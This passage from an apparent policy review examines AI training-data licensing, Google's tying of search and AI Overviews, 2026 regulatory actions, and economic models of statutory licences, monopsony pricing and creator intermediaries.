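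Owners have a good reason to avoid exclusivity. If five developers would each pay $50 million a year for an archive, a developer that wanted exclusive rights would have to offer more than $250 million a year. That could be worth paying for an essential archive, since a monopolist can earn more than several competitors together, but no newspaper's archive is essential to a general model, for the reasons Sag gives. An exclusive contract could do more damage in retrieval, where users want today's reporting from a particular paper, or in a specialised field where one company owns most of the good material.

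The effect also depends on copyright. If training is fair use, an exclusive training licence doesn't stop a rival from training on copies it obtained lawfully. The licence shuts the rival out only from material it can't otherwise get, such as paywalled articles or posts that a platform supplies through a private feed. Jing says exclusive deals would lock competitors out however the courts rule on fair use, which is true of private archives but not of the open web.

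Peukert's claim is more cautious than García's. It covers deals that are exclusive only in practice, because the first buyer gets earlier access, a discount or better terms. Reddit's contracts fit this description fairly well. Two companies, Google and OpenAI, have access, and Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had taken posts without a licence. Anyone may apply for a licence, but a small developer has little to offer, so the price could exclude it as effectively as an exclusivity clause.

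### Google and the price of appearing in search

Publishers can't realistically refuse Google, so it doesn't need an exclusive contract. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) reports that Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK. Publishers have long let Google copy their pages for its search index, and Google has sent them readers in return. Since 2024 Google has also placed summaries called AI Overviews above the ordinary results for many searches. Its Gemini model writes them using publishers' pages, and many readers of the summaries don't visit those pages.

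Madhavi Singh and Fiona Scott Morton argue that Google's conduct breaks American antitrust law. Singh is a competition lawyer at Yale, and Scott Morton is a Yale economist who was chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division. They describe the conduct as tying, in which a company supplies one thing only to customers who also accept another. A publisher that wants a place in the search index has to let Google use its pages in AI answers. They also say that Google has monopsony power, meaning it is a large enough buyer to hold the price it pays below the competitive level. The price here is the traffic Google sends back to publishers, which has fallen while Google takes more from them.

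Part of their evidence comes from the Justice Department's successful case against Google's search monopoly. In 2023 Google introduced Google-Extended, a setting that let publishers refuse AI training, and promised that using it would not affect their search ranking. The Reuters Institute later found that 79% of leading US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers but only 36% blocked Google's AI. Some publishers evidently didn't trust the promise. Testimony at the trial then showed that the setting covered only models from Google's DeepMind laboratory. The search division still used the same pages for AI Overviews. Internal documents showed that Google had considered several ways to give publishers more control, including a separate choice for search and AI, but had rejected them.

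According to one of those documents, honouring the opt-outs would have removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens. Singh and Scott Morton describe this as half of Google's training corpus and conclude that half of publishers had opted out, but the figures don't support either claim. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about ninety times as many, so the 160 billion tokens are more likely to be one dataset than everything Google used. The opted-out half may also have come from far fewer than half of the publishers, if the largest sites were the most likely to opt out. The document does show that a great deal of text came from owners who had opted out.

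To prove a tie, a plaintiff must show that two products are separate and that the company forced people to take both. Singh and Scott Morton argue that the products are separate because publishers already sell AI rights on their own to OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and because Google ran a search engine for years without AI answers. They infer force from publishers' repeated requests for an opt-out that wouldn't remove them from search.

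A lawsuit would still be difficult. American courts usually judge ties in software by weighing harm against benefit. Singh and Scott Morton cite a study by Michael Carrier, a co-author of the copyright article above, which found that 97% of antitrust cases judged this way between 1999 and 2009 failed at the first stage, where the plaintiff has to prove harm to competition. Google would also say that AI Overviews make search better. Singh and Scott Morton reply that harm to suppliers is enough, and that a benefit to searchers can't excuse it. The Supreme Court was less strict in a 2018 case about American Express, where it considered the effects on shoppers and shops together.

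Paid licences could favour Google over other AI developers because it may not have to buy the material they do. If OpenAI offers a publisher too little for its current articles, the publisher can block OpenAI's crawler, but it has not been able to make the same threat against Google. If courts required everyone else to buy licences, Google's rivals would bear the cost while Google kept collecting much of the same material in exchange for search listings. Smaller search engines such as DuckDuckGo and Ecosia are also at a disadvantage because they send publishers too little traffic to demand the same terms as Google.

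### The objection that this is a copyright problem

The 2026 white paper *Groundhog Day for Publishers* argues that competition law is the wrong way to get publishers paid. It comes from the International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank generally sceptical of antitrust intervention. The paper does accept that Google's AI Overviews take traffic away from websites. One study it reviews estimates that they cut daily visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Another found no clear loss for news publishers after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 but a decline after Google introduced AI Overviews.

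To support this, ICLE imagines cases in which publishers lose traffic and antitrust law can do little. A new company with no market power might offer summaries as good as Google's. Google might put its summaries in a separate app, in a market where it isn't dominant. Or it might pay a few publishers it considers valuable and ignore the rest, which a company is normally free to do. In each case the publisher's real complaint is that somebody used its work without paying, which is a question for copyright law. ICLE wants antitrust authorities to look instead at whether Google's control of search keeps people from trying other AI assistants, because ChatGPT and Claude have no comparable place to put their answers.

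These examples show that antitrust can't solve all of the publishers' problem, but they don't answer the narrower complaint about tying, which concerns Google's actual conduct in a market where a court has found it to be a monopolist. ICLE's stronger point is about timing, because if courts decide that summarising a page without permission is lawful, it becomes harder to argue that Google is forcing publishers to give up a right. Even then, publishers would have lost control over access. They can block other companies' crawlers whatever copyright law says, but until 2026 they could keep their pages out of Google's AI features only by giving up some or all of their visibility in search.

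Like ICLE, Singh and Scott Morton think the danger comes from joining AI answers to a dominant search engine. Singh and Scott Morton are mainly concerned with the publishers who supply the answers, and ICLE with the AI companies that compete to give them.

### What regulators did in 2026

The UK acted first, on 3 June 2026, when the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and out of fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adjusts a finished model. Google has nine months to comply. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to credit publishers clearly and give them figures on how users respond to their content in AI answers. Publishers that opt out keep their search ranking, and Google said it would offer the controls worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*).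 Google told the CMA that letting publishers choose page by page was feasible but would take the full nine months (PPC Land, *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*).

The CMA expects the order to put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate payment. The largest will probably benefit most. If one newspaper opts out, Google can usually summarise another paper's report of the same event, since copyright doesn't protect facts. The newspaper then loses its link in the summary, with little effect on Google. Opting out would hurt Google only if many publishers did it together, or if one of them had reporting that nobody else could supply. Tobitt (2026) reports in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that Google has begun to sign content deals that prevent the publisher from opting out of AI indexing. Those deals could bind the publishers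 whose opting out would hurt Google. This is close to Peukert's prediction that money would go to a few sellers while the others had a right worth little on its own.

Since December 2025, the European Commission has been investigating whether Google used publishers' work in AI answers without paying them properly or giving them a real choice, and whether it gives itself access to publishers' and YouTube creators' material that rival developers can't get on similar terms. Over the summer, the Commission asked publishers whether Google's new opt-out was useful, with replies due by 28 August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. In October, five French publishers' groups added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups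 over AI Overviews*. The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

A separate EU order deals with the competition between AI companies that ICLE considers more important. Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reports that in July the EU told Google to open Android, its phone operating system, to rival AI services and to share search data with competitors. The order should help other assistants reach users, but publishers receive no payment under it.

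France has gone furthest in using competition law to get publishers paid. In July 2026 its competition authority ordered Meta to negotiate in good faith over payment for news. A French press association then asked the authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, according to Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026).

The United States has left the question to private plaintiffs. Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, and Chegg, an online education company, sued Google under antitrust law in 2025. That September, the judge in the Google search monopoly case declined to order an AI opt-out for publishers as part of the remedy. Singh and Scott Morton noted in early 2026 that American regulators had not acted.

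### Is copyright what concentrates AI?

Terry Hart, answering Carrier and Slater on the copyright blog Copyhype, rejects the idea that paying for works threatens competition. He points out that AI companies also pay engineers, chip makers and power companies, and that nobody proposes making those inputs free so that start-ups can compete. Gathering and cleaning unlicensed data is expensive too, as Anthropic's book-scanning project showed, and the company treated even the existence of the resulting collection as a trade secret. Large companies would therefore have better data than small ones even without copyright.

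Hart is right about the cost of the other inputs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. A company with $100 million in annual sales would struggle to build such a model even if every book and newspaper were free. Licence fees matter more for a company like Ross, which wanted to build a specialised tool and needed a rival's content more than a vast number of chips.

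Licences aren't fully comparable to chips, though, because a start-up can rent chips by the hour and pay for more as it grows, while a flat fee for an archive is due in full however few customers the start-up has. The leading developers paid for the chips they used to build their early models, but not for most of the text. A duty to license that began now would make newcomers pay for text that incumbents had mostly used for free, unless it also made incumbents pay for their past use.

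Carrier and Slater's best evidence is the data that large platforms already own. Google's and Meta's terms of service let them train on what their users post, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram each have more than a billion users. Google has also scanned 40 million books, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. If courts forbid the use of pirated collections, every other developer will have to scan books itself. Singh and Scott Morton add that YouTube's creators can refuse to let outside companies train on their videos but can't refuse Google.

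This evidence also supports Hart's argument. Google would keep its advantage from YouTube and its scanned books even if training were free for everyone. But free training would let a competitor use the public web without paying, while compulsory licences would make it pay for the public web on top of the cost of matching what Google already has. The added cost would depend mostly on whether small developers paid a flat fee or one that rose with their sales.

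Hart also quotes Barnett's warning that weak property rights can lead to concentration. If nobody can sell data, only companies that fund it from another business can afford to produce it, and such companies are hard to imitate. García fears the same kind of integrated company but expects it to result from licensing. Neither has shown that it is happening for the reason they give, and Google, the clearest example, built its search engine and bought YouTube long before developers began paying for training data.

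*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that data doesn't keep new companies out. Its evidence is that by November 2024 sixteen AI laboratories had produced models better than GPT-4, which had been far ahead of the field a year earlier. It also concludes that existing antitrust law can deal with any data owner or AI developer that abuses its position. But the paper lists scraping the public web among the ways a newcomer can get data, and says that most of the popular models had trained entirely on publicly available material. The count of sixteen therefore shows how many companies can enter when text is mostly free, and there is no evidence yet of how many would enter if they had to license it first.

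## The case for a regulated or collective licence

Supporters of a regulated or collective licence accept that individual contracts favour the largest companies, but they don't conclude that training should be free. Their proposals differ on who pays, who sets the price, who shares out the money and whether an owner can refuse.

### Licences that the law would impose

Peukert argues for a statutory blanket licence, under which a developer would pay a regulated fee and could then train on copyrighted material from the web. A public body would set the fee and revise it as evidence built up about which data improves models. By contrast, a federal court sets the fees of the US music societies ASCAP and BMI only when the society and a user can't agree. Collecting societies would pass the money on to owners. Peukert expects larger AI firms to pay more, which suggests a percentage of sales rather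 than a flat fee. Peukert discloses membership of VG WORT and GEMA, two German societies of the kind that would handle the money.

García proposes a "compulsory access license" that would start only after an exclusive deal. An owner could sell one developer exclusive rights for perhaps six months. After that, any developer could use the material on statutory terms without the owner's consent. The Copyright Royalty Board, the panel of judges that sets the American rate for new recordings of songs, could set the royalty. García would have it set somewhat below a fair market price. This would make the license a penalty default, a legal fallback so unattractive that people prefer to write their own contracts.

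Owners could escape García's licence by not signing exclusive deals. Most known deals don't appear to be exclusive, so the licence would seldom apply. It would not help a start-up that can't afford Reddit's price, or a novelist whom no developer has approached. If there were an exclusive deal, the low statutory rate would give rivals a reason to wait six months instead of bargaining.

The US Copyright Act gives owners six exclusive rights, such as copying and public performance, none of which mentions machine learning. Frank Pasquale, Thomas Malone and Andrew Ting propose a seventh, "learnright", which would let owners decide who may train AI models on their work. This would settle the fair use dispute in owners' favour and give them the clear property right that Barnett and Smith want. But it would not set a price or create a way to pay people, and small owners would still need a collecting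 society to bargain for them.

Other proposals replace bargaining with a levy. In 2024 Pasquale and the law professor Haochen Sun suggested combining a simple opt-out with a charge on AI providers, an approach that Sag thinks cannot work at internet scale. The most detailed recent version is *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), from the European think tank Open Future. It would charge companies a percentage of their EU revenue from selling access to models trained on publicly available content, regardless of where they trained the models. In return, copyright owners could no longer use the EU opt-out to keep public pages out of training.

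The money would go into one EU fund. Collecting societies would distribute the larger part to creators and other owners, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Research and free releases of open-source models would be exempt. Open Future consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and Mistral had already called for a European levy. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) supports a levy-funded pool for the open web but opposes giving owners a personal right to payment.

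| Proposal | Who pays, and on what base | Where the money goes | Can an owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peukert's statutory licence | Every developer, probably a share of sales | Owners, through collecting societies | No |
| García's compulsory access licence | Developers that want material under an exclusive deal, at a statutory royalty | The owner of that material | Only by avoiding exclusive deals |
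| Learnright | Any developer, at a negotiated price | The owner, or a society acting for the owner | Yes |
| Open Future's fund | Companies selling model access in the EU, a share of that revenue | Creators, other owners and public institutions | Only by putting work behind access controls |

The levy addresses part of Sag's objection, because a developer can pay a percentage of revenue without finding out who owns each work. But the fund still has to decide whom to pay, and Sag's doubts about tracing a work's influence apply fully to that decision.

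Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani also look beyond free use and strong property rights in *Market Design for AI* (2026). Together with Dai, they have proposed a data intermediary.

### Licences already on sale

Collecting societies can sell AI licences without a new law. STIM, which represents Swedish songwriters and music publishers, launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music in September 2025. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up. STIM requires software that traces generated music back to the songs that influenced it. If the tracing proves reliable, it would solve the payout problem for music. Sag considers that problem insoluble for language models. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency, best known for photocopying licences, has announced a licence for training generative AI. Australia's Copyright Agency has extended its business licence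 to cover AI, and VG WORT sells an AI licence in Germany. In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center has a training licence.

Collective licensing schemes for AI training have few members. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* cites a 2025 EU Council questionnaire that found collecting societies in the EU still rarely license works for training. A society can license only the works of owners who have joined, and small creators often lack the time or knowledge to do so. A developer that buys the licence therefore still risks claims from owners who haven't joined. The society also has little leverage, because developers can license directly from the largest owners.

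Owners' behaviour elsewhere suggests that few would join a collective licence quickly. Peukert cites a study of LAION, a large collection of web images, in which about 7 in 10,000 owners opted in to AI use and about 2 in 100 opted out. People tend to stay with whatever rule applies by default. But nobody offered those owners money to opt in. Low membership is also less of a concern in music, where established collecting societies already represent most professional songwriters.

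### Peukert's welfare model

A compulsory licence would cover copyright owners who refuse to join a collective one. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a paper for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, makes a mathematical case for compulsory licensing. Its model adds up what users gain from AI beyond what they pay, the profits of AI companies and the income of creators, then subtracts the cost of making extra creative work and of running the licence.

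The value of AI to users depends on the works available for training:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of it that developers can use. If γ is above 1, missing works reduce the value of AI more than proportionally, because the owners who withhold them are not typical. Freshness, μ, is the flow of new works divided by λD, the number needed to replace works that have gone out of date, and is capped at 1. The exponent m sets how much stale data reduces the value of AI.

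Users buy less AI as the price p rises, according to p = A − BQ, where Q is the quantity they buy and B is the slope of the demand line. Developers pay a royalty r, a share of their sales, and the price becomes:

p = A(1 − κ) / (1 − κr)

Here κ runs from 0 for a monopoly to 1 for perfect competition. A higher royalty shrinks the denominator and raises the price, so users bear much of the cost. The pool for creators is F = (1 − τ) × r × sales, where τ is the share lost to administration. The pool pays for new work until μ is back at 1. Beyond that point, a higher royalty only raises prices, so the best rate is the lowest one that restores the flow of new work.

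To put numbers on this, Peukert used the following values:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users' valuation of AI, A | 404 | An experiment that offered Americans money to give up AI tools |
| Competition, κ | 0.988 | Makes sales match estimated US revenue of about $2.25 billion |
| Fall in new work without payment | 21.4% | Uploads to Unsplash, a stock photo site |
| Rate at which works go out of date, λ | 1.5% a month | Training data that loses half its value in three to five years |
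| Sensitivity to freshness, m | 0.5 | Judgement |
| Cost of one new work | $1.64 | A 2011 estimate for a song, adjusted for inflation |
| Effect of missing works, γ | 2.88 | The study of LAION |
| Administration, τ | 10% | The average of 19 European collecting societies |

Peukert then compared four policies. The royalty rates below follow from the profits and administrative costs that he reports.

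| Policy | Total welfare, $ billion a year | Implied royalty, share of AI sales |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence: all works available, regulated royalty | 98.8 | About 50% |
| Licensing market: owners must agree, and bargain with developers as equals | 84.6 | About 97% |
| Exception: all works available, no royalty | 79.8 | None |
| Exception with opt-out: owners may withdraw works, no royalty | 73.9 | None |

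The exception performs badly because it reduces new work. Welfare rises with the square of A, and with m at 0.5 A rises with the square root of μ, so a 21.4% fall in new work reduces welfare by 21.4%. An opt-out reduces welfare further because it also removes existing works. Under the statutory licence, creators receive about $2.2 billion but spend almost all of it making the work that would be missing under the exception, so they end up only $3 million better off. Users gain most, although the price of AI roughly doubles. They value AI at so much more than they pay that the higher price reduces use by only about 1%.

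In Peukert's model, the licensing market does worse than the statutory licence because owners, bargaining as if they were one seller, take about 97% of AI sales and push the price up more than twentyfold. Peukert blames the market's failure on expensive rights clearance and patchy coverage, but at such a high royalty nearly every owner in the model agrees to license, so coverage is almost complete. Owners would collect roughly $38 billion a year before costs, whereas Peukert counts actual AI deals worth at least $300 million in total by September 2025. The $14 billion advantage of the statutory licence is therefore an argument against a single powerful seller. It is weak evidence about today's scattered owners, who are more likely to be paid too little to support new work.

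### What could reverse the ranking

Peukert describes the results as illustrations, not policy advice, and provides an online tool for changing the assumptions. The weakest assumption is the cost of new work. The model counts the stock of work as 404 units, the same number as A. Creators must add about 6 units a month, or 1.5% of the stock, to keep it fresh, and AI discourages 1.3 of them. At $1.64 each, the shortfall costs about $2, which the paper reports as $2 billion. In effect, Peukert assumes that 1.3 billion missing works would cost $1.64 each. Nobody has counted the missing works, and few professional songs cost so little.

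The paper also compares a monthly loss with yearly benefits. At 1.5% a month, the stock loses about 17% of its value in a year, and replacing a year's missing work would cost about $24 billion. In the model, a statutory licence is better than a free exception only if that cost is below roughly $20 billion. Correcting this mismatch alone could therefore make the free exception the better policy.

The result is less sensitive to how much freshness matters (m). With the published costs, the statutory licence does better than the exception unless m is below about 0.06, a level at which a 21% shortfall in new work would hardly affect users. Such a low m is plausible for novels or mathematics, but not for news. For Fagan, the practical question for any licence is at what point lost content harms a model, and Peukert agrees that the evidence on this is poor.

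A deeper difficulty is that the money might not restore the missing work. Photographers on Unsplash give their pictures away, so those who stopped uploading may have resented AI training more than they missed an income. In the model, the pool also pays only for work that would not otherwise exist, but a collecting society can't identify that work. If the society paid equally for every new work, nearly four-fifths of the money would go to people who would have made their work anyway, and the royalty would have to exceed 80% of sales to have the same effect. Payments for older works would raise the required royalty further.

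The high percentages partly reflect the small market in the model, which covers only American users in 2025. The roughly $2.4 billion in royalties, before administration costs, would be about 3.5% of sales for the developer in the earlier example, which has sales of $68 billion. Peukert concedes that the best royalty moves towards zero if the AI market is concentrated or administration is wasteful. His κ of 0.988 implies near-perfect competition, but he chose it to match the low prices of 2025, which investors may have been subsidising. No companies enter or leave the market in the model, so it can't be used to test whether the licence would help start-ups, and that part of his case rests on the argument about equal terms.

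If the assumptions hold, a regulator should err on the side of a high rate. In the published calibration, setting the royalty ten percentage points above the best rate costs less than $0.2 billion a year, because it mostly moves money from users to creators. Setting it ten points too low costs about $7 billion, because creators produce too little new work.

### What governments have done

The European Parliament did not adopt Peukert's recommendation. According to the Kluwer post, Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026 called for voluntary collective licences sector by sector. It also asked the Commission to require full transparency from AI providers and to presume infringement by those that fail to provide it. The EU's intellectual property office would manage opt-outs and support the licensing. The resolution doesn't bind the Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation.

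On 29 September the European Commission opened a consultation on AI and three other copyright subjects, with replies due by 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). One part of the questionnaire covers AI licensing and enforcement. The Commission is considering "targeted" changes to copyright law (Satellifacts, *Commission européenne / Droit d'auteur*, 2026), which suggests something smaller than a general statutory licence. The EU's highest court has yet to rule in *Like Company*, its first case on generative AI, but an adviser to the court gave an opinion on 3 November.

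In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a mandatory blanket licence in a working paper. Under it, developers could train on any work they had accessed lawfully, and owners could not refuse. A government-appointed committee would set the royalties as a share of revenue, and a single non-profit body would collect and distribute them.

The proposal has since stalled. The committee promised a second paper within two months but had not prepared it by early October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). On 24 July, the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that Justice Amit Bansal provisionally treated the training as fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart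 to fair use. The judge said that needing licences from many sources would make language models uneconomic. That reasoning doesn't count against a blanket licence, which would replace those many licences with one. But if the ruling stands, developers in India will have little reason to support a law that makes them pay.

### The Berne Convention and the right to refuse

A statutory licence also has to comply with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. It expressly allows compulsory licences for broadcasting and for recording songs, but has no such clause for AI training. Otherwise, under the "three-step test", countries may permit copying only in certain special cases, and only if it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

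The Kluwer post doubts that a broad training licence would pass the three-step test for copyright exceptions. A World Trade Organization panel has read the test's "special cases" to mean clearly defined and narrow ones, and a training licence might cover almost every work in existence. Defenders can point to the private copying exception, which also affects vast numbers of works and has survived. A precise definition of the permitted use may therefore matter more than the number of works.

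The normal exploitation condition is easier to satisfy, because each work earns so little from training that losing control of that use hardly affects its market. It becomes harder to satisfy if the licence also covers a model's outputs, which can compete with the originals. If the licence covers only copying for training, developers remain exposed to infringement claims when a model reproduces a text, as OpenAI was in the GEMA case. A licence that satisfies the treaty may therefore be too narrow to be very useful to developers.

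Fair payment could make the prejudice to authors reasonable, but a statutory licence would still take away their right to refuse. An author might object to a particular company or use, and payment would not resolve that objection. A US appeals court raised similar concerns in 2001 when it declined to let Napster pay a compulsory royalty instead of stopping. Peukert replies that owners who withdraw their work ignore the harm to everyone else, because models trained on unrepresentative data give biased answers. He also favours weaker bargaining power for owners, because in his model owners with full power would reduce welfare by $35 billion a year. His reply will persuade only readers who see copyright purely as an economic tool.

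Peukert answers the complaint that a licence would let infringers off by saying that it could apply only to future works. Courts would then still have to decide whether developers may train on existing works, and the licence would no longer provide the broad access that makes it attractive in the model.

Open Future tries to preserve some choice by excluding paywalled and other restricted work from its scheme, so the owners could still refuse or negotiate. A newspaper with subscribers could easily use that freedom, but a blogger would have to give up public readers to keep a post out of training.

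## The case that payment alone will not call forth new work

Most supporters of collective and statutory licences expect creators to make more work once money reaches them. In Peukert's model, for example, the royalty pool goes directly towards the missing work. Sceptics answer that creators can receive a fee and still have little reason to make anything new. Three groups of researchers modelled this argument mathematically in 2026. One group blames the market power of the developer that buys the work, another points to how a platform sets prices once it has to pay for data, and the third points to the developer's superior knowledge of what data is worth. All three explanations are theoretical, so how convincing they are depends on how well their assumptions fit the actual market.

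### What a dominant buyer pays for effort

Farboodi and colleagues imagine one AI developer and many creators. The developer wants to estimate X, the best answer to a user's question, and each creator's work gives an imperfect reading of it:

s = X + ε + βη

Here ε is the creator's own error, which shrinks with effort. The shared error, η, is a convention or prejudice that runs through everyone's work, and β measures how closely a creator follows it, from near zero for an original creator to high for an imitator. Effort h costs the creator ch²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

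The developer first offers each creator a price p per unit of effort. Each creator then works until the next unit would cost more than it earns, which happens at h = p/c. The developer combines the works into its best estimate of X and earns revenue equal to the estimate's precision, K.

For a wholly original creator, each unit of effort adds one unit to K. The socially best level of effort is therefore h = 1/c, where the creator's marginal cost, ch, equals 1. The developer has monopsony power, so to get more effort it has to raise the price on every unit, including those it was already getting. It pays ch² in total, and an extra unit costs it 2ch. It therefore buys only 1/(2c), half the socially best level.

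A lump sum has no effect on effort in this model, because creators keep it however hard they work. Many real licences are closer to lump sums than to payments per unit of effort. A flat annual fee for a newspaper's archive gives the newspaper a reason to report more only if it expects the extra reporting to raise the fee at renewal.

Farboodi and colleagues also conclude that creators would produce nothing if developers could train on their work for free. That follows only because creators in the model have no readers, no other customers and no wish to write for its own sake. People published large amounts of text on the web long before any AI company paid for it.

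Adding readers to the model makes the comparison more realistic. Suppose c is 1 and readers pay a creator 0.5 for each unit of effort. With free training, the creator supplies 0.5 units. A developer that had to pay would offer 0.25 a unit, and the creator would supply 0.75. The best level would be 1.5, so payment produces 50% more work than free training but only half of the best level. If readers paid 1 or more, the developer would offer next to nothing, because creators would do the work for their readers anyway.

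### Why original work loses most

When creators' work shares an error, the value of extra effort depends on how much similar work the developer already has. Farboodi and colleagues show that one more unit of a creator's effort adds (1 − βΛ)² to the precision of the estimate. Here β is how much of the shared error that creator's work carries, and Λ depends on everyone's effort and on how much of the error their work carries. For an original creator, β is zero, so each unit of effort always adds 1. An imitator's effort adds less, and the amount falls as more imitators' work comes in.

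Among news reports of one event, the first is worth a lot and the tenth almost nothing, so the best level of effort from each imitator is already low. If the developer cut that effort further, it would lose more in precision than it would save in fees. Original work keeps its value however much of it the developer buys, so the developer gains more by buying less of it to keep the price down. A wholly original creator ends up at half the best level of effort, while each creator in a market of very many equally imitative ones ends up at about 79%. Farboodi and colleagues call this gap the "originality penalty".

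In one example, two creators have β values of 1 and 1.7. The best effort levels are 0.245 for the more original creator and 0.020 for the imitator, but the market produces 0.162 and 0.036. The more original creator works about a third less than would be best. The imitator works nearly twice as much as would be best, because the developer uses the imitator to make up part of the shortfall.

The name is slightly misleading, because original creators still earn more. In the example, the developer pays the more original creator over four times as much per unit of effort as the imitator. The penalty is the gap between what they do and what would be best. It also has exceptions, since a creator whose work is almost wholly redundant can lose proportionally more than an original one.

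The model also defines original work as more accurate work. That definition suits journalism, research and reference writing, but it is of little help in understanding a novel that departs from convention without being closer to a correct answer.

### What a second buyer would change

This result depends mostly on the assumption of a single buyer, which doesn't fit the market for large catalogues, where OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed licences. The assumption fits better where one company controls access to an audience, as Google does in search.

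How much a second buyer would help depends on whether the developers are buying exclusive use. If two developers bid for exclusive use of a wholly original creator's work, they would raise the price to 1 and the creator's effort to 1/c, the best level for work that only one company uses. But García and Jing fear that exclusive contracts will shut out smaller developers.

Most licences let the owner sell the same work again. If c is 1 and two developers that don't compete for the same users make separate offers, each gains from the effort the other pays for. Each would offer a third, and the creator would supply two-thirds of a unit instead of half. The best level would double to 2, because twice as many developers use the work. More buyers therefore mean more income and more new work, but the total falls even further short of the best level.

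The developer must also be able to observe effort and pay for it. Farboodi and colleagues point out that AI companies already pay according to measures of quality, such as tests for computer code, scores against a marking scheme, and verified qualifications. These measures suit work commissioned for training much better than books or newspapers.

### The curse of precision

Farboodi and colleagues extend the model over time to ask whether the market corrects itself. In this version, data goes out of date, so the developer has to keep buying it. Creators are either originals or imitators. As AI tools improve, imitators rely on them more and their work becomes more alike, and the developer then trains on that work. They call this the "curse of precision". Unlike in model collapse, people still produce all the new work.

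The developer pays everyone the same price. Once the imitators' work adds almost nothing, that price cannot exceed:

p* = 1 / (1 + imitators per original)

With nine imitators for every original creator, a developer has to buy ten works to get one useful one, so it would pay at most 0.1 per work. If it could identify the original creators, it would offer them 0.5.

If the originals then leave, no amount of imitators' work can raise the model's precision above a fixed limit. Suppose imitators follow the shared error with a β of 1, and the error has a variance of 1. Without feedback from AI tools, the limit is 1. If feedback adds 2 to the variance for each unit of precision, the limit falls to 0.5.

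This part of the argument is weaker than the static one. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that original creators would have no reason to leave if the developer could pay them a separate price. Large publishers negotiate their own prices, so the risk of creators leaving applies mainly to text that developers buy in bulk. Farboodi and colleagues also assume that the developer considers only current profit, but one that planned years ahead would pay more to keep original creators.

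In the model, a low price alone does not make originals scarce. It assumes that imitators respond more strongly to price than originals do, so a falling price drives imitators out faster and raises the share of originals. Originals could still become scarce for other reasons, such as better-paid work elsewhere or cheap AI tools that bring in many more imitators.

### An intermediary that bargains for everyone

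Farboodi and colleagues propose that an intermediary represent all creators in one negotiation with the developer. It would pay each creator the full marginal value of their effort, which leads them to supply the best amount of effort. But paying that much can leave the developer with no profit. With two wholly original creators, for example, the developer would pay out everything the data was worth. The intermediary therefore adds fixed sums, which move money between the parties without changing anyone's effort.

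The table works this out for two wholly original creators, with c equal to 1, no running costs and equal bargaining power.

| | Developer deals with each creator | Intermediary deals for both |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit of effort | 0.5 | 1 |
| Effort by each creator | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value of the data to the developer | 1 | 2 |
| Payment to each creator, after any fixed sum | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Each creator's gain after the cost of effort | 0.125 | 0.25 |
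| Developer's profit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Output and each creator's gain both double. Farboodi and colleagues call the fixed sum a base subsidy, but in this case it is a fee of 0.25, which the intermediary passes on to the developer as a discount. They reject a similar scheme run by the developer itself, partly because creators would distrust a buyer that charged them in advance. An intermediary could deduct the fee from what it pays out.

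The intermediary would divide the creators' share of the gains by estimating how much each person adds to the total as everyone's effort rises together from zero to the best level. Original creators would receive the largest shares because they add the most.

The developer in the table earns 0.5 either way. If the intermediary demanded more, the developer would earn more by approaching the creators separately. The scheme therefore works only if enough creators refuse to negotiate separately, and Farboodi and colleagues leave open whether the law would have to make them join. They also expect the scheme to need an exemption from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from setting prices together.

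They acknowledge that their proposal is not "a definitive policy solution", because it assumes that the intermediary has full information and acts faithfully for its members. It would have to know each creator's costs, effort, originality and other opportunities. This is a strong assumption, especially as the curse of precision depends on the developer being unable to tell original creators from imitators. If a company that trains AI models can't tell them apart, a collecting society probably can't either. Prices would also become harder to judge over time, because an intermediary can start from what readers pay for a work but would lose that guide if AI companies became the main customers.

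*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes a similar remedy for a different reason. Vincent, Prewitt and Li argue that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero and only companies with market power can profit from it. They want journalists, researchers and artists to form organisations that bargain with AI companies over how their work is used and what the companies disclose, as well as over money. Governments would issue "safe harbours", rules confirming that such joint ventures don't break antitrust law.

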